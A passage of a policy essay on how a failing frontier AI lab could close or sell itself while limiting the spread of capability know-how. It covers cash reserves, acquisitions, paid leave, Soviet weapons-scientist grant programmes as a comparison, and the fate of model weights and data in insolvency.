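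Papers alone leave out the routines, the part of safety know-how most likely to disappear, so a lab could also publish how its release reviews work, who can stop a release, and examples of reviews that changed a decision. It could also give its safety tests to an independent evaluator under a written licence. If the lab goes bankrupt, American law generally lets the evaluator keep using the patents, copyrights and trade secrets the licence covers, even if the trustee wants to cancel it.

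Publishing has drawbacks. A detailed test for a dangerous ability could help someone trying to develop that ability. A lab can reduce this risk by giving sensitive tests only to evaluators and governments, but fewer developers would then learn from them. Writing up internal procedures also takes time from the people who run them.

### Cash for an orderly end

A lab can close in an orderly way only if it stops while it still has money. Contracts for computing power are the biggest obstacle, because they can cost far more than the staff. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, about 16 per cent of the roughly $800 billion it had committed to computing power. Anthropic was profitable and such contracts normally run for years, so these figures don't mean that it is close to failure. But if its revenue collapsed, its suppliers would be by far its largest creditors.

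The amount a smaller lab needs depends on how quickly it can cancel its contracts. With invented numbers for a lab of 300 people:

Paying 200 technical staff $600,000 each for a year costs $120 million. Three months' notice on a computing contract of $200 million a month costs $600 million. Security, lawyers and help finding jobs cost another $30 million. The total is $750 million.

If the lab has $2.25 billion and spends $250 million a month, it could keep going for nine months, but it has to stop after six to protect its $750 million reserve. The main drawback is losing those three months, when a new model or a new investor might have saved the lab. Shortening the notice period to one month would cut the reserve to $350 million and give back more than half of the lost time, so it may be worth paying more for a contract that the lab can cancel quickly.

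The board should choose the trigger in advance, since managers trying to save a company nearly always see a reason to continue for another month. It should also start offering retention pay to key staff well before the trigger is reached, because in the Swedish bankruptcies top talent was already leaving at a higher rate in the three years before bankruptcy.

Whether a board can put safety ahead of price depends partly on the company's legal form. Directors selling control of an ordinary Delaware company generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and against its stated purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the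 board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A board like Anthropic's has more freedom than an ordinary one to accept a lower offer from a more careful buyer, but this freedom shrinks as insolvency approaches, because the directors then have to protect creditors.

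### Selling the lab or its team

A sale to a leading lab keeps most of the team together at a company that has least to learn from it. In the earlier scenarios, this spread about as much capability as the lab's survival. But it also concentrates talent. The leading company becomes stronger, perhaps fast enough to make its rivals cut corners, and fewer independent labs are left to criticise it or hire its unhappy employees. If Kim's figures for start-ups hold, at least a third of the acquired staff will also leave the buyer within about a year, and they could take their know-how to other companies.

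The lab can ask the buyer to promise to continue the lab's release reviews and preserve its safety team's authority. But the people who negotiated those promises will work for the buyer after the sale, so the promises are more credible if an outside body, such as a non-profit that used to own shares in the lab, has the right to enforce them.

Competition law can push a failing lab towards the buyer that would spread its capabilities the most. In the United States and Europe, authorities may allow a merger that would otherwise harm competition if the company being bought would fail anyway. The parties usually have to show that no buyer less harmful to competition was available, which generally means no weaker competitor. If a weaker competitor has plenty of computing power but no frontier model, selling it the team would create a new frontier developer.

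A licence-and-hire deal is faster and usually avoids a long merger review. But the buyer chooses whom to hire, and may want the people who train models more than those who test them. The rest of the staff may scatter, and the start-up can usually license the same technology again. The lab could ask the buyer to hire the whole safety team. It could also set aside part of the fee for the remaining staff and agree not to license its training methods to anyone else. That agreement makes the deal more like a merger, so it may attract the review both sides hoped to avoid.

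### Joining a safer project

A lab could instead help a developer that it considers careful. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI later cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways its structure gave it good incentives.

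The clause would be hard to apply to a failing lab because it covers a lab that is losing a race, not one running out of money. It also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and doesn't specify who decides whether a project is safety-conscious or whether assistance means sharing staff, computing power or code. The company that has to give up its own ambitions would also judge whether the condition had been met.

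OpenAI's commitment to step aside is now uncertain. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports this as the end of the commitment. That goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI still had the charter containing the commitment on its website in June 2026. The company has stopped emphasising the clause but does not seem to have formally withdrawn it.

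A lab that wants a usable version of this promise could tie it to its own finances. For example, its board could promise to open talks with one of several named developers when its cash falls to twelve months' spending. This would give staff time to decide whether to move, and people who joined the lab for its safety aims may be more willing to follow it to a developer that shares them. But the named developers would know the lab had few alternatives, so they could offer very little. The promise might also frighten investors and customers and so hasten the lab's failure. And an agreement between competitors that one will stop competing can break competition law.

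### Closing with paid leave

A lab that finds no acceptable partner can close, pay its technical staff for a year and help them find work that does not involve training frontier models. If training methods improve at the central estimates given earlier, a team that learned nothing during that year would then need roughly three to six times as much computing power as a frontier lab to train an equally good model. Even a short period of paid leave can therefore make much of the team's know-how less valuable.

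British employers can often hold staff to a notice period on full pay. In California, employees can usually resign at any time and non-competes are void, so a lab can only offer paid leave, and that offer competes with what other labs will pay. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no failing lab could match. People who were tired, undecided or committed to the lab's aims would probably accept paid leave, but those whom rivals wanted most would be the most likely to refuse it.

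Helping staff find jobs may do more for safety know-how. In the earlier example, people who joined independent evaluators accounted for most of the safety benefit of a lab's failure. If evaluators want to hire ten of the lab's safety staff but can't afford them, the lab could pay those ten salaries for two years. At $400,000 a year each, that would cost $8 million, about a fifteenth of the $120 million for the technical staff's leave.

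| Way to end | Where capability know-how goes | What happens to safety know-how | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a leading lab | Mostly to one company that already has much of it | Staff have jobs, but the buyer's routines usually replace the lab's | Fewer independent labs and a stronger leader |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Key staff go to one company, while the start-up keeps its technology | Depends on whom the buyer wants | Staff left behind may scatter |
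| Joining a safer project | To a developer the lab has chosen | Good chance of keeping teams together | Low price, concentration of talent, possible breach of competition law |
| Closure with paid leave and placement | Nowhere for some months, then to many places | Some can go to evaluators | Up to a year's pay, and the most sought-after staff may refuse |

### Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have paid experts to stay out of dangerous work before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were left with little or no pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. The United States and its allies feared that some of these scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, the American response included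 creating jobs for former weapons scientists. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the best-known programme, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave these scientists grants for civilian research.

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether such grants worked. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber), they surveyed physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Among people with Western grants the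 share was 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. For every 100 scientists:

If the two groups were otherwise alike, Western grants reduced the number willing to go by 13 (25 − 12), or about half.

The published figures don't fit together exactly, because two groups of equal size with shares of 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, not 21. The bigger problem is that the groups may have differed from the start, since scientists who sought Western grants may already have preferred to work with the West. Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go, according to the abstract of a conference paper with the same title, which gives the sample as 602. This could mean that contact with Western colleagues mattered more than money, but the same result would appear if Western grants had gone to people who already leaned towards the West.

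The survey also measured only what people said they would consider doing. It missed anyone who had emigrated in the ten years since the Soviet collapse. The Russian nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey also missed many of the people who knew most about designing bombs. The International Science and Technology Center, whose grants Ball and Gerber were assessing, paid for the work.

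Ganguli's study of a different programme gives stronger evidence that small grants can change what scientists do. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to scientists in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The two groups should have been much the same apart from the grant, which makes this a fairer comparison than Ball and Gerber's. Among scientists near the cut-off, the grant more than doubled the number of papers they published and made them more likely to stay in science. More than 26,000 people received it, at a total cost of about $13 million (26,000 × $500). The published version (Ganguli, 2017) found long-lasting effects.

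The individual grant seems to have kept some scientists from emigrating, but only in Moscow. The best applicants also received $1,000 to share with their research teams, and this extra money seems to have made emigration more likely, probably because it kept their research going until they found a job abroad. A fund that keeps a failed AI lab's researchers productive might likewise help them get hired by a rival a year later. The scientists Ganguli studied did basic research, so her results don't directly show how weapons designers would have responded.

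Nobody knows how much weapons know-how reached hostile states. Many of Russia's leading scientists went to the United States and Europe, and thousands more left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 people emigrated from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, and that most of their destinations are not public. A former director of a Biopreparat institute wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) describes Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at a Soviet weapons institute and came under suspicion of helping Iran. He denied it and said his work had not concerned nuclear weapons.

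Know-how could also leave without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how concern shifted to foreign students learning about weapons at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg on security grounds. An AI researcher on paid leave could similarly advise a rival for a few hours a week, so the leave terms would have to cover consulting and teaching as well as jobs.

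### Where the comparison breaks down

Money is the most important difference. Soros could pay a year's salary with $500 because hardly anyone else was paying Soviet scientists. When an AI lab closes, its rivals are usually hiring and can offer its best researchers a raise. The Soviet evidence is therefore most relevant to staff with few good offers, such as safety testers who want to work for a non-profit.

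Most people also agreed that helping North Korea build a bomb was wrong, and most of the Russian scientists surveyed supported limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. By contrast, moving from a failed lab to Google or Meta is legal and respectable, and the researcher may believe the new employer is careful. A programme that treated such moves as a security threat would get little cooperation.

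Governments paid for the Soviet programmes because they had a clear interest in them. No government has a comparable programme for AI researchers, and a government might prefer that its own country's companies hire a failed lab's team. Safe work is also harder to distinguish from dangerous work in AI. A bomb designer who starts studying solar cells has changed fields, but an AI researcher who moves to training models with human feedback may still be making them more capable.

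Other differences make the problem easier in AI. A failed lab may have a few hundred people whose know-how matters, not many thousands. That know-how goes out of date within a year or two, whereas a bomb designer's can remain useful for decades. A programme for AI staff would cost far more per person, but it could end much sooner.

### Who gets the weights, code and data?

If a lab becomes insolvent before making other arrangements, an administrator or trustee will try to sell what it owns. Lenders with a claim on particular assets get the proceeds of those assets first. In the United States, unpaid wages rank ahead of most other debts, but only up to about $17,000 per employee. A promise of a year's paid leave is therefore worth little unless the lab has already put the money in a separate trust.

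Model weights and code are usually the lab's own property, and a buyer can use them at once. Training data is harder to sell, because a lab often holds it under licences that it cannot pass on without the owner's consent, and privacy law restricts the sale of personal data. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in September 2026 SpaceX was considering buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct start-ups to train its Grok models. The talks were informal and might come to nothing. Google had earlier offered $10 million, or less than two cents per message, for the records of the collapsed airline Spirit, which included 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Another bidder later offered more. Constantin also notes that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data that it never had the right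 to use.

An AI lab's messages could be much more valuable to a rival than an airline's. They would show which experiments failed, what the engineers thought was wrong and how they fixed it, which published papers leave out. Documents used to lose much of their value when the people who understood them left, but a buyer that uses AI agents to search millions of messages may now recover more of a lost team's know-how than it could have a few years ago. A lab that deletes routine messages after a few months would leave less to sell, but it would also lose a record that its engineers and safety reviewers use, and it must keep anything that a court or regulator may need.

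Managers who think the weights are dangerous may want to delete them as well, but they have to decide this while the lab can still pay its debts. Once insolvency is likely, destroying a valuable asset could make the directors personally liable to creditors. If the weights are sold instead, a buyer with good intentions may be able to outbid the others. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought most of it, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million, beating a drug company's offer of $256 million.

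Funders who care about safety could prepare for such an auction by lending to the lab early, with the weights and code as security. If the lab failed, they would be first in line for those assets and could bid the debt it owed them instead of cash. Other lenders would have less security and might charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

Someone has to guard the model weights until the sale, whoever ends up with them. Weights are easy to copy, and security staff can leave like anyone else. An unpaid cloud company could also cut off access to the servers or delete what is on them. The example sets aside $30 million for security, lawyers and job placement. This is a small part of the reserve, but the lab should protect the security money first, because a single stolen copy of the weights could spread more capability than most of the departing staff.
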